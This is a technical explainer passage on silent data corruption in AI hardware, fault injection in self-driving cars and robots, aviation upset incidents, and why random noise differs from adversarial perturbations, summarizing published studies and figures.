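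Google has published part of the missing information. When Mitra and colleagues ran tests on processors that they already knew to be defective, the median was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 51 days. For defective AI accelerators doing real training work, the median was 916,000, or one every 45 days. If one chip in 1,000 is defective and each errs at the median rate for processors, the average over all chips is

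0.001 × 820,000 = 820 FIT

Two large training operations allow a rough check. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report that silent corruption caused six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion weights. The training ran on 16,384 GPUs, for a total of about 21 million GPU-hours. At ByteDance, Lei and colleagues ran an automatic checker during 35 million GPU-hours of training and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs.

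| Fleet | Event counted | Events | Chip-hours | Average rate per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Wrong output in a test | (estimate above) | | 820 FIT |
| Llama 3 | Interruption put down to silent corruption | 6 | 21 million | 280 FIT |
| ByteDance | Confirmed silent corruption | 18 | 35 million | 510 FIT |
| ByteDance | Silent corruption that visibly disrupted training | 3 | 35 million | 90 FIT |

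These rates are surprisingly close given that they count different things, but none is precise. The Google estimate uses a median, so the true average could be much higher if a few chips are very bad. When engineers replayed the work that had exposed the faults in ByteDance's defective GPUs, some GPUs failed every time and others failed about once in 100 million attempts. The Google estimate could also be too high, because it assumes that defective chips stay in service, whereas operators remove those they find. ByteDance's checker recorded 13 incidents in the first half of the trial and five in the second, as the faulty GPUs left the pool.

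The Llama 3 figure is probably too low, because a problem counted as an interruption only if someone noticed it. At ByteDance, only three of the 18 corruptions caused a noticeable problem.

The average error rate also doesn't show how unevenly errors are spread across chips. At 820 FIT, one chip in 1,000 would have such a defect and err every seven weeks or so, while the other 999 would not have the defect. Averaged over all the chips, that is one error per chip every 139 years. A carmaker would have a small number of cars with repeated errors, which is a different problem from a tiny risk shared equally by all of them.

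Every incident that Lei and colleagues confirmed came from a GPU that later repeated the error, so they found no soft errors. This supports the view that defects are now the larger problem in data centres. However, some of their checks examined only a sample of the calculations, and sampling is much more likely to catch a chip that errs repeatedly than a one-off particle strike. One of the faulty GPUs had flipped a bit in memory without triggering its error-correcting code, although *SDCs in the Wild* rules out memory as a source in the cases it covers.

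### Most interruptions are not silent

Silent corruption causes a small share of the failures in a large cluster. Tom's Hardware reports that the Llama 3 training run had 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Six of them, or 1.4%, were attributed to silent corruption.

Meta's newer Prometheus cluster in Ohio began with about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 accelerators, according to ServerNews, which cites The Register's account of Meta's figures. A year later Meta had cut this to around 11. The Llama 3 cluster had about four by the same measure. Prometheus connects its accelerators in groups of 72, and one failure could stop work across a whole group, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean worse chips. The figures include every kind of failure that forces a return to saved work, with no separate count for silent corruption.

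Meta recently added AMD GPUs to a fleet that had used only NVIDIA's for this work. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent data corruption among the new problems that appeared at scale. It reports that the rate of training failures has more than halved from its peak, but doesn't give the rate.

### What happens to a model trained on faulty hardware?

Ma and colleagues studied how real defects affect training, using 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same language model on both, with the order of every operation fixed. This made the results from healthy servers identical bit for bit, so any difference had to come from the defect.

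The researchers first checked individual calculations. After each block of the model, they compared the two sets of numbers and replaced the faulty server's results with the correct ones to stop errors from building up. Twelve of the 15 servers produced errors. On the worst, an average of 2.9% of the numbers from one type of calculation were wrong, while on the mildest the share was less than one in 100 trillion. The errors often came in bursts separated by long periods of correct results.

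Next they looked at the gradient, the set of adjustments that each training step makes to the weights. This time they let errors build up within a step and restored the correct weights at the end. At worst, the error was only 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

Finally, the researchers let the errors accumulate. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, was practically identical on healthy and faulty servers, so an engineer watching it would have seen nothing unusual. But the weights drifted apart, and at similar speeds on most of the faulty servers, including those that rarely erred. Even a tiny error seems to be enough to make training produce different weights, though not necessarily worse ones.

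Results from fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for a particular task, mostly support this. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On a reading test called CosmosQA, the model from the healthy server scored 90.8%. Fourteen of the 15 models from faulty servers scored between 89.7% and 90.8%, and gave different answers from the healthy server's model on at most 6.2% of the questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy server changed 6.7% of the answers.

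The remaining model scored zero. Its loss had jumped near the end of training, which left no time to recover. The loss on two other servers had jumped similarly earlier in the run, and their models ended up normal.

These experiments ran each model entirely on one faulty server, which exaggerates the effect of small errors. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs averages the gradients from one bad server with those from many good ones. But averaging doesn't help if an error produces "not a number" (NaN), since any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. Meta describes how one such value can spread through a cluster and halt it. The comparisons slowed the servers down, which seems to have made some defects appear less often than they would in normal use.

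ByteDance's engineers encountered silent wrong answers in a real training job. They restarted a model ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss jumped in six of the runs, at different steps. A software bug would usually have caused the jump at the same step each time. Engineers may spend weeks on such cases, mainly because they suspect the software first and look for a bug that doesn't exist.

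For a safety-critical network, a subtle change is probably more worrying than a complete collapse, which any test before release would reveal. A subtle change could pass those tests, and it would then be present in every car that received the model, including cars with perfect chips.

### Wrong answers from a finished model

There is less field evidence about inference. Meta warns that a defective chip can give wrong results to thousands of users before anyone identifies it, but doesn't say how often this happens. Small errors are especially hard to trace because nobody knows the correct answer.

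Meta uses the parameter vulnerability factor (PVF) to decide which parts of a network need the most protection. PVF is a version of the propagation probability for stored weights, and it measures the chance that corrupting a given weight makes the output wrong. Engineers can run the fragile layers on more robust hardware and the others on ordinary chips. They have to recalculate PVF when the network's design changes.

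The PVF can't replace a count of errors in service, because it doesn't measure how often weights become corrupted. It also doesn't cover the many defects described above that are in the arithmetic circuits rather than the stored weights. A defect in those circuits may also distort several video frames in a row, so comparing frames protects against it less well than against sensor noise.

### Cars, aircraft and implants

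All the rates in this section come from data centres and may not hold for other machines, such as cars. Alibaba keeps the temperature and power supply of its servers nearly constant, whereas a car's computer may start at −20°C and later run in summer heat. Some defects appear only at certain temperatures, so a car could expose faults that a server would not. A car's chip also has to last longer, often well over a decade. But most cars are parked for most of the day, so their chips run for far fewer hours than a GPU that trains models around the clock.

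The chips also differ. A data-centre GPU is much larger than the processor in a pacemaker, so it has more places for a defect. Carmakers and medical companies may test each chip more thoroughly, and their designs often include protections that ordinary servers lack. Aircraft fly where cosmic neutrons are hundreds of times more common than at sea level, so soft errors will make up a larger share of their faults.

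Commercial secrecy makes it harder to adjust for these differences. Gizopoulos notes that companies treat failure rates as valuable trade secrets, and few want to tell customers how often their chips give wrong answers. To estimate the rate for a car, an outsider would need to know the share of defective chips, how often each one makes errors under driving conditions, and how many of those errors change a decision. Google's figures, the most detailed of those above, cover only the first two, and only for servers.

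## When does a wrong output become a dangerous action?

In a self-driving car, a wrong output becomes dangerous when it lasts long enough, or comes at a bad enough moment, to affect the car's motion. The driving system gets a new output from its network many times a second, compares it with earlier outputs and other sensors, and limits how sharply the car may steer or brake. An error that lasts one frame seldom gets past these checks and limits, but one that lasts several seconds often does.

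### Duration and size

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with a camera that takes 30 frames per second moves one metre per frame. If a fault hides a stopped lorry for one frame, the car starts braking one metre late, or 60 metres late if the fault lasts two seconds.

Suppose the network should have detected the lorry from 100 metres away, and the car needs 75 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s². If the network misses the lorry for one frame, the car still stops with 24 metres to spare. If it misses the lorry for two seconds, the car has only 40 metres left to brake and hits the lorry at about 20 m/s.

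In steering, duration matters even more. A wrong command that accelerates the car sideways at a m/s² for t seconds moves it off course by

d = ½at²

The car's sideways displacement d grows in proportion to the size of the error, but with the square of its duration. A gentle sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s² moves the car one metre in two seconds, enough to cross a lane marking. An error ten times as large that lasts one frame moves it 3 millimetres during that frame, although the car keeps a little sideways speed until the next commands correct it.

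A limit on how sharply the software may steer or brake therefore works best against large, brief errors. A small, lasting error can stay below the limit. Designers also can't make the limit very tight, because the car sometimes has to swerve or brake hard.

Most systems also smooth their estimates over time. A simple filter predicts the distance to the car ahead, then moves that prediction part of the way towards each new measurement:

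new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

Suppose K is 0.2, the car ahead stays 30 metres away, and a fault makes the network report 50 metres. After one bad frame the estimate is 34 metres, after five it is 43, and after ten it is 48. So the filter removes most of a brief error, but if the error persists, the estimate almost fully reflects it within a third of a second. A radar that still measures 30 metres would pull the estimate back.

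Smoothing therefore helps against a flipped activation or random sensor noise, but much less against a flipped weight, a defective multiplier, glare or fog, because these can spoil many frames in a row.

### Searching for dangerous moments

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, injected faults into two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, running in simulation. They counted it as a hazard when the car came within one metre of the nearest object in its path or left its lane.

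Researchers flipped bits in the results of randomly chosen GPU instructions during 2,400 runs of DriveAV. The flips changed a steering, throttle or brake command in 1.9% of runs and made the software crash or hang in 7.35%. None caused a hazard, though by the 3/n rule from an earlier section, the true hazard rate could be as high as one in 800 runs. Some transient faults made the software misclassify an object for up to eight frames, about a second at the study's 7.5 frames per second, before new sensor data corrected the mistake.

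The researchers then overwrote the outputs of whole software modules, for instance by setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting an obstacle. An error in a single randomly chosen frame never caused a hazard, but some errors that lasted many frames did. In one run, 30 consecutive frames of full throttle (four seconds) left the car too little time to stop. In another run with 30 bad frames, the car sped up and then braked harder to compensate.

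To find moments when a single bad frame would be enough, Jha and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the system's variables affect one another. (Despite the name, it is unrelated to the neural networks in the car.) They recorded a normal drive, then took each frame and used the model to predict how each of 41 possible errors would change the car's speed and heading. From this they calculated a safety margin:

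δ = distance the car can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop

An error was critical if it reduced δ from a positive number to zero or less. Finally, they simulated each critical error to see whether the prediction was right.

In three Apollo drives of 2,400 frames each, the model identified 561 critical errors, of which 460 (82%) caused a hazard in simulation. About 95% of these hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian. All 561 errors fell in 68 of the 7,200 frames. Typical dangerous moments were when the software first detected a pedestrian, when the car began to brake, and when it turned with no car ahead to follow. The drive in which nothing was in the car's way had no critical frames.

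None of the errors the model selected were in the object class reported by the camera, but 15% of the critical errors were in the object class computed from all the sensors together. The system can use its other sensors to correct an error in one sensor's output, but once it has combined the outputs, it has nothing left to check the result against.

Jha and colleagues' method was about 760 times faster than trying every error, counting all three drives and both steps of the method. They report that it was 3,690 times faster, taking four hours instead of 615 days. But the 615 days cover only one of the three drives, and the four hours leave out the 54 hours spent simulating the critical errors.

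They also contrast their 460 hazards with 5,000 random injections that caused none. There were 295,200 possible errors across the three drives, and about one in 640 was hazardous, so 5,000 random picks from that set should have included about eight hazards. But the random tests also included bit flips in the GPU, which seldom push a command to its maximum, so the comparison is less direct than it seems. The study is good evidence that a large error is dangerous only at certain moments, but it doesn't show how often a real hardware fault would cause such an error.

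### False perceptions at a junction

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, measured the effect of duration more directly. They simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights and, in about half, altered the information that the perception software passed to the control software. The results therefore apply whether the original cause was a chip, a sensor or the network itself. In the unaltered runs, about 1% of crossings ended in a collision, and the car's closest distance to other vehicles averaged 8.6 metres.

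| False perception | Odds of a collision, relative to normal runs | Reduction in closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 | 1.4 m |
| Blind strip in the field of view | 4.9 | 1.9 m |
| Rotated view | 2.5 | 1.7 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 | 1.6 m |
| Late information | 1.8 | 1.1 m |
| Shifted positions | 1.5 (not significant) | 1.5 m |

Errors that came and went multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.3 and permanent errors by 3.9, raising the collision rate to roughly 3% and 5% respectively. Collisions did not increase significantly when the probability of a false perception was 1% or 5%, but at 50% the odds were 8.5 times higher. Similarly, delaying information by 20 simulation cycles made no significant difference to collisions, but delaying it by 40 cycles tripled the odds.

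These figures depend heavily on the layout of the junction. Rotating the car's view 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while rotating it to the left had no significant effect. Collisions were rarer than normal when the false perception concerned the third car on the cross street.

The distances are harder to interpret, because false perceptions reduced the closest distance by about as much at a probability of 1% (1.6 metres) as at 25%. If the errors were the only cause, more frequent errors should have had a larger effect, so the two sets of runs may also have differed in some other way.

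### When the fault stays in the weights

Zhao and colleagues tested persistent errors in openpilot. They counted two hazards, following too closely and leaving the lane, and recorded forward and side collisions separately. As an earlier section reported, well-chosen pairs of flipped bits often caused crashes even when the moment of the flip was random. Choosing the moment as well raised forward collisions only from 21.5% to 24.5% of runs, and side collisions from 59% to 61%. Timing adds little because the corrupted weight will still be there when a dangerous moment arrives. The researchers also drew the random moments from a part of the drive when the car was moving fast and close to the one in front, so the moments were not fully random.

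Steering errors became dangerous fastest. When the flips made the car steer to one side, it left its lane or followed too closely after an average of 1.3 to 2.2 seconds, and collisions came after just under three seconds. Openpilot requires a driver to supervise it, but even an attentive driver would have little time to take over.

The bit flips that Zhao and colleagues picked at random caused no collisions, but all of them were in sign bits, so the result doesn't show that random flips in exponent bits are equally harmless.

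Newer test rigs inject sensor faults and chip faults into the same system. *FaultGene* (2026) describes one that connects driving hardware to a simulated road. The rig can delay sensor data, misalign a sensor, or flip bits in the registers of the processor and GPU while the car is driving. If data arrive too late for the perception software to use, the rig counts the frame as lost.

### Robots that can't recover

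A robot may fail at a task even after a fault has ended. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026), researchers locked one of a robot's joints for a number of steps, released it, and let the network try to finish the task. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot succeeded. By the time the joint was released, the robot's posture was unlike anything the network normally encountered, so the robot could fail even if the network computed correctly. The fault was mechanical, but a chip fault that moved the arm to the same position would cause the same problem.

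*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies networks that turn pictures and instructions directly into robot movements. Three chosen bit flips reduced simulated task success from 88% to zero, while 300 random flips did not reduce it. The number of chosen flips needed to cause failure depended heavily on the design of the last stage, which produces the movements. Networks that generate a movement by gradually refining it took 100 to 300 chosen flips to fail.

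Some robots use one network to plan and another to carry out each step. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this design with an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. They injected the kind of random errors that occur when a chip runs at too low a voltage. Both networks tolerated about one wrong bit in 10 million. As the error rate rose further, the planner failed much sooner than the controller. Xie and colleagues trace this to unusually large activations in the planner and the normalisation steps that follow them. How often each network runs may add to the difference, since the controller chooses a new action at every step, but the agent can follow a bad plan for 600 steps before it gets a new one.

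All three studies counted a failure when the robot or agent didn't complete its task, so their failure rates are a poor measure of physical danger. A robot arm that stops moving and one that hits a person both count as failures. Driving tests have the same problem. In some of the drives that Ceccarelli and Secci simulated with a damaged camera, the car correctly stopped for another vehicle and then never set off again. Stopping avoided a collision, but a car that stays stopped on a motorway could cause one.

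### Two aircraft that pitched down

Aircraft accidents provide some of the best-documented examples of brief computer errors that injured people. Both aircraft in the cases below used conventional flight-control software, not neural networks.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began to send false values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), explains how these values got past the aircraft's protections. The flight computers compared three measurements of the angle at which the wings met the air. If one of the two they normally used differed sharply from the others, they ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for single spikes but failed when several spikes came 1.2 seconds apart.

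The resulting command to pitch down lasted less than two seconds. The movement threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts undone.

The air-data unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, much like the GPU that wrote a correct number to the wrong place. It sent the false data as valid, without a fault message. Investigators never established what triggered the mislabelling. They considered a software bug and electromagnetic interference unlikely, and had too little evidence to confirm or rule out a particle strike. The failure had occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, a rate of about 23 FIT.

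The second case led to a worldwide recall. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet of altitude, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, which summarises the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

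Airbus concluded that a recent software release had made one of the flight computers vulnerable to bit flips caused by particles. On 28 November it recalled about 6,000 aircraft, and airlines had to restore the previous version before the next passenger flight. *Single Event Upset*, an account from the Belgian solar-physics centre SIDC, calls a high-energy particle the most likely trigger.

Official documents are more cautious. In July 2026, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* from EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, still described the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor, and warned that in the worst case the same problem could overload the aircraft's structure. The French accident investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, says that the event probably happened while control was switching from one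 flight computer to another, and doesn't mention radiation. Three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's manufacturer, Thales, use this to dispute the radiation explanation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. But both explanations could be true, because data corrupted by radiation might have caused the switch.

The NTSB's investigation was still open in May 2026, when the safety engineer Dewi Daniels published *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). Aircraft systems usually survive bit flips because several computers do the same calculation and outvote one that goes wrong. Daniels suspects that the new release added a function that the other computers didn't check, but says this is a guess.

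### Tesla cameras in glare and fog

The third case does involve neural networks, but the suspected problem is poor visibility rather than a faulty chip. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software after a car using it killed a pedestrian. The software relies on cameras alone, and it is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has made them unreliable and warn the driver to take over.

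In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency closes an investigation or seeks a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software gave no warning or warned only just before impact. In some, it had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla later updated the warning system, but the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents.

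On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by 12 August, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技 that relays a report by Electrek. One request concerns an internal document whose title translates as "Radar saves us". Tesla stopped fitting forward radar, which works well in fog, to two of its models in 2021.

On the same day, NHTSA closed another investigation, into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas. It had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Braking for no reason can cause a rear-end collision, but the driver behind has a chance to react. If the software misses a vehicle ahead and the driver isn't watching, the car may not brake before it hits that vehicle.

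### Why a faulty network would leave little trace

Investigators did not trace any of these accidents to a hardware fault inside a neural network. Zhao and colleagues write that real incidents have already involved the effects they study, but they cite an article about a Toyota court case, which concerned conventional throttle software, and two papers about deliberate attacks.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such accidents don't happen, because this kind of fault would be hard to prove. A flipped bit disappears when the computer restarts and reloads its weights. Even the Qantas air-data unit, which investigators could examine in detail, worked normally after its power was switched off and on.

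Networks also miss pedestrians and misread lane markings when their chips are working, so a wrong output alone doesn't prove that the hardware failed. To show that a chip was at fault, investigators would need the exact sensor data and software version from the moment of the crash. They could then run the same input on a healthy chip and compare the results. They couldn't do this if the car had saved only a compressed video and the final steering commands.

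A permanent defect should be easier to find because it stays in the chip, but the chip has to survive the crash and the test has to recreate the conditions that trigger the defect. Manufacturers often failed to recreate those conditions when testing Google's defective processors. Crashes can also be hard to count. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led the company to under-report crashes in which its software was in use.

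## Why must random noise be so much larger than a chosen perturbation?

A network's answer depends on sums over thousands of pixel values. Random changes to those values mostly cancel in the sum, whereas an attacker can choose changes that all push the sum in the same direction. To change the answer for a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, random noise typically has to be about 388 times as large as the best chosen perturbation. That figure assumes the network's decision boundary, the surface separating one answer from another, is nearly flat.

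We can represent a picture as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of the three colours in each pixel. For a 224 × 224 picture, d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. The size of a perturbation, whether random or chosen, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these numbers.

- The noise error rate, μ, is the probability that the answer changes when every number receives independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ.
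- The distance to the nearest error, ε, is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the answer.

The risk from accidental noise depends on μ, and the risk from an attack depends on ε.

### Where the √d comes from

A very simple classifier might add up all 150,528 input numbers and compare the total with a threshold. An attacker who raises every number by 0.001 raises the total by about 150. If each number instead goes up or down by 0.001 at random, the total typically moves by 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.39. The two perturbations have the same length, but the chosen one moves the total about 388 times as far.

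The same ratio holds when the weights are unequal, because the boundary is still flat. The attacker's shortest route is perpendicular to the boundary and has length ε. Random noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions has a total length of about σ√d, but only about σ of that lies along the attacker's route. For that component to reach ε, the total length must be about ε√d.

If the nearest error is at distance 1, an attacker can reach it with an average change of 0.0026 per number, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit picture. Random noise would need a typical change of 1 per number, which is the full range from black to maximum brightness and would make the picture unrecognizable.

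*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved the √d result for classifiers with flat boundaries. It also gives an example of a perfectly accurate classifier that a very small change can cause to make an error. Each picture contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, and the pictures with vertical lines are very slightly brighter all over. A classifier that uses only total brightness labels every picture correctly, but an invisible change in brightness is enough to change its label.

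### Gently curved boundaries

In real networks, the boundaries between classes are curved. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the √d result still roughly holds if the boundary between two classes is flat enough. They measure curvature by the radius R of the largest ball that can touch the boundary at its most curved point without crossing it. For a single random direction, their condition requires R to be at least 5d times the distance to the nearest error. For a 224 × 224 picture, 5d is more than 750,000.

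The condition is so strict because a random step of length ε√d moves the input only ε closer to the boundary, and almost all of the step runs parallel to the boundary. Over that parallel distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about ε²d/2R. This bend is small compared with ε only if R is much larger than dε/2.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied an intermediate case, in which an attacker may combine only m randomly chosen directions. The shortest successful perturbation then has a length of about

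ε × √(d/m)

An attacker who can use all d directions needs a perturbation of length ε, the minimum that changes the output. With only one direction available, the required length rises to ε√d, as for random noise. An attacker restricted to 1% of the directions needs only 10ε, which may still be invisible.

This formula was tested on 1,000 pictures for each of several networks. For two ImageNet classifiers, the measured lengths were on average within 4% of the prediction, even when m was a hundredth of d. This confirms a factor of up to 10, but not the full 388. The estimated curvature of the boundary also met the condition only for m of about d/1,000, so the evidence for the full factor is less direct.

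In one experiment, the researchers used only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions. The formula predicts a factor of about 15 in this case. They found a combination too faint to see that made the network classify the picture as a pineapple.

Sensor defects such as stripes and smears are also restricted to a few patterns, but nobody picks the worst combination. The full factor can be split in two:

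√d = √(d/m) × √m

The first part is how much larger the noise must be because it is restricted to m patterns, and the second is how much larger it must be because the choice among them is random. Faint stripes with fixed spacing but varying strength and position have m = 2, so a random example is typically within a factor of about 1.4 of the worst. Testers can therefore find the worst case for a simple defect by trying a modest number of variants, but this would not work for independent pixel noise.

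However, the √(d/m) part assumes that the patterns are unrelated to what the network responds to, which may not be true of lens and sensor defects. In Ceccarelli and Secci's tests, 500 scattered dead pixels did little harm, but mild colour fringes, which shift edges, did a great deal.

### Estimating the distance from the noise error rate

With a flat boundary, noise causes an error whenever the part of it that points towards the boundary exceeds ε. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−ε/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turn this around to get the distance from the error rate:

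ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

In one example, a network makes errors in 1% of trials with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 2.33σ, or 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the typical length of the noise does. In three dimensions, typical noise has a length of 0.17, less than the distance to the error. The small images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, have 3,072 dimensions, so typical noise has a length of 5.54, or 24 times the distance to the error.

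To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network got each picture wrong 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with an attack that takes many small steps. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. A network trained to resist attacks deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. The researchers concluded that noise errors and adversarial examples have the same origin, because both lie beyond the same nearby boundary and adversarial examples are the points beyond it closest to the original picture.

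One of the paper's examples fits a flat boundary less well. With noise of σ = 0.08, the model classified a picture of a panda as a "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of trials, which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. The search found one at 0.189. But a search for errors of any class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A flat boundary that close would have caused the model to misclassify about 38% of the noisy pictures, and the paper doesn't report how many it did.

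They also use a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If noise of strength σ causes errors at rate μ, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the example above, at least half would be within 0.23 of an error. The theorem gives no such limit for the clean picture, but an attacker who intercepts a camera's output starts from a noisy picture.

### Training with noise and training against attacks

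If both kinds of error lie beyond the same boundary, training that moves the boundary away should help against both. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images and training on attacked images each increased both the tolerance to noise and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, while attack training had the larger effect on distance. The results for other kinds of damage were more complicated, as the table of accuracies on corrupted CIFAR-10 images shows.

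| Corruption | Ordinary training | Trained on attacks | Trained on noise (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

An engineer who looked only at the average would choose one of the two special methods, and the car would then do much worse in fog.

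MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was an exception to the link between resistance to noise and resistance to attacks. A network trained to resist attacks had apparently learned to convert each pixel to pure black or white, which protected it from small attacks by removing small changes. But in strong noise (σ = 0.3), it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

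### Noise that misses a nearby error

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about what noise can reveal. They took 20,480 ImageNet pictures, attacked those that a ResNet50 classified correctly, and succeeded on 94.2% of them. They then tested each of these vulnerable pictures with 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times as large as the successful attack. The network misclassified only 2.5% of the pictures even once. For VGG19, an older network, the figures were 97.1% and 1.4%.

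Both papers rely on nearly the same geometry. Ford and colleagues increase the noise until errors are common enough to count, then infer the distance to those errors. Sutton and colleagues instead start with a known error and ask how often noise would produce it, which depends on how many standard deviations away the error is.

| Distance to the nearest error | Noise error rate with a flat boundary |
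|---|---|
| 1σ | 16% |
| 2.3σ | 1% |
| 3σ | 1 in 740 |
| 5σ | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 10σ | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 38.8σ (the ResNet50 test) | 1 in about 10³²⁹ |

A computer testing a million noisy images per second would need about four billion years to find an error 10σ away. In the ResNet50 test, the noise was ten times as long as the attack, but its σ was only 10ε/388, where ε is the attack's length. The known error was therefore 38.8σ away. Noise tests can reveal an error only if it is within a few σ, where noise causes errors often enough to measure.

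At the last row's odds of one in 10³²⁹, no picture should have failed, yet 2.5% did. Sutton and colleagues searched along only one direction per picture, so the nearest error may be much closer than the one they found. A flat boundary would have to be less than a tenth as far away to explain a failure within 2,000 tries. Alternatively, the boundary may curve towards the picture. The experiment is good evidence that noise usually misses errors that an attacker can find easily, but the distances it measured are only upper limits on the distance to the nearest error.

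Sutton and colleagues also identify a case in which random noise does find errors. If typical pictures lie closer to the boundary as the number of dimensions grows, the part of the noise that points towards the boundary remains comparable to their distance from it. Noise tests miss errors because of the gap between typical pictures and the boundary.

Suppose an engineer adds noise with σ = 0.01 to a 224 × 224 picture a million times and sees no errors. By the 3/n rule, the error rate is probably below 3 in a million. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is then at least 4.5σ away, a distance of 0.045. Changing about 130 of the picture's 150,528 numbers by one brightness step produces a perturbation of that length. The test is therefore good evidence that noise at that level rarely causes errors, but almost no evidence that the network can withstand attacks.

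An error that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many plain random trials to measure, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) instead uses multi-level splitting, which keeps the noisy pictures that came closest to an error, varies them, and repeats. If a tenth of the pictures pass each stage, 23 stages are enough to measure a rate of 10⁻²³. But this method steers towards errors, so it is partly an attack.

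### Does noise training help against attacks?

The two papers do disagree on this question. Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit. Sutton and colleagues, who trained small networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, found little benefit and a large loss of accuracy. With their strongest noise, which could change each pixel value by as much as the whole brightness range, accuracy at telling ships from trucks fell from 95.8% to 74.6%, and the share of correctly classified pictures that they could successfully attack fell from 78% to 62%. For birds and cats, that share rose slightly.

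Part of the disagreement probably comes from how Sutton and colleagues measured success. They counted a picture as vulnerable if any perturbation of length up to 5 worked along their chosen direction, so their measure wouldn't change if the distance to the nearest error grew from, say, 0.1 to 0.3. With their mildest noise, the average successful attack was shorter than without noise training in all nine pairs of classes they report. That may be because noise training makes a network smoother, which helps a single-direction attack find the boundary even if the boundary is no closer.

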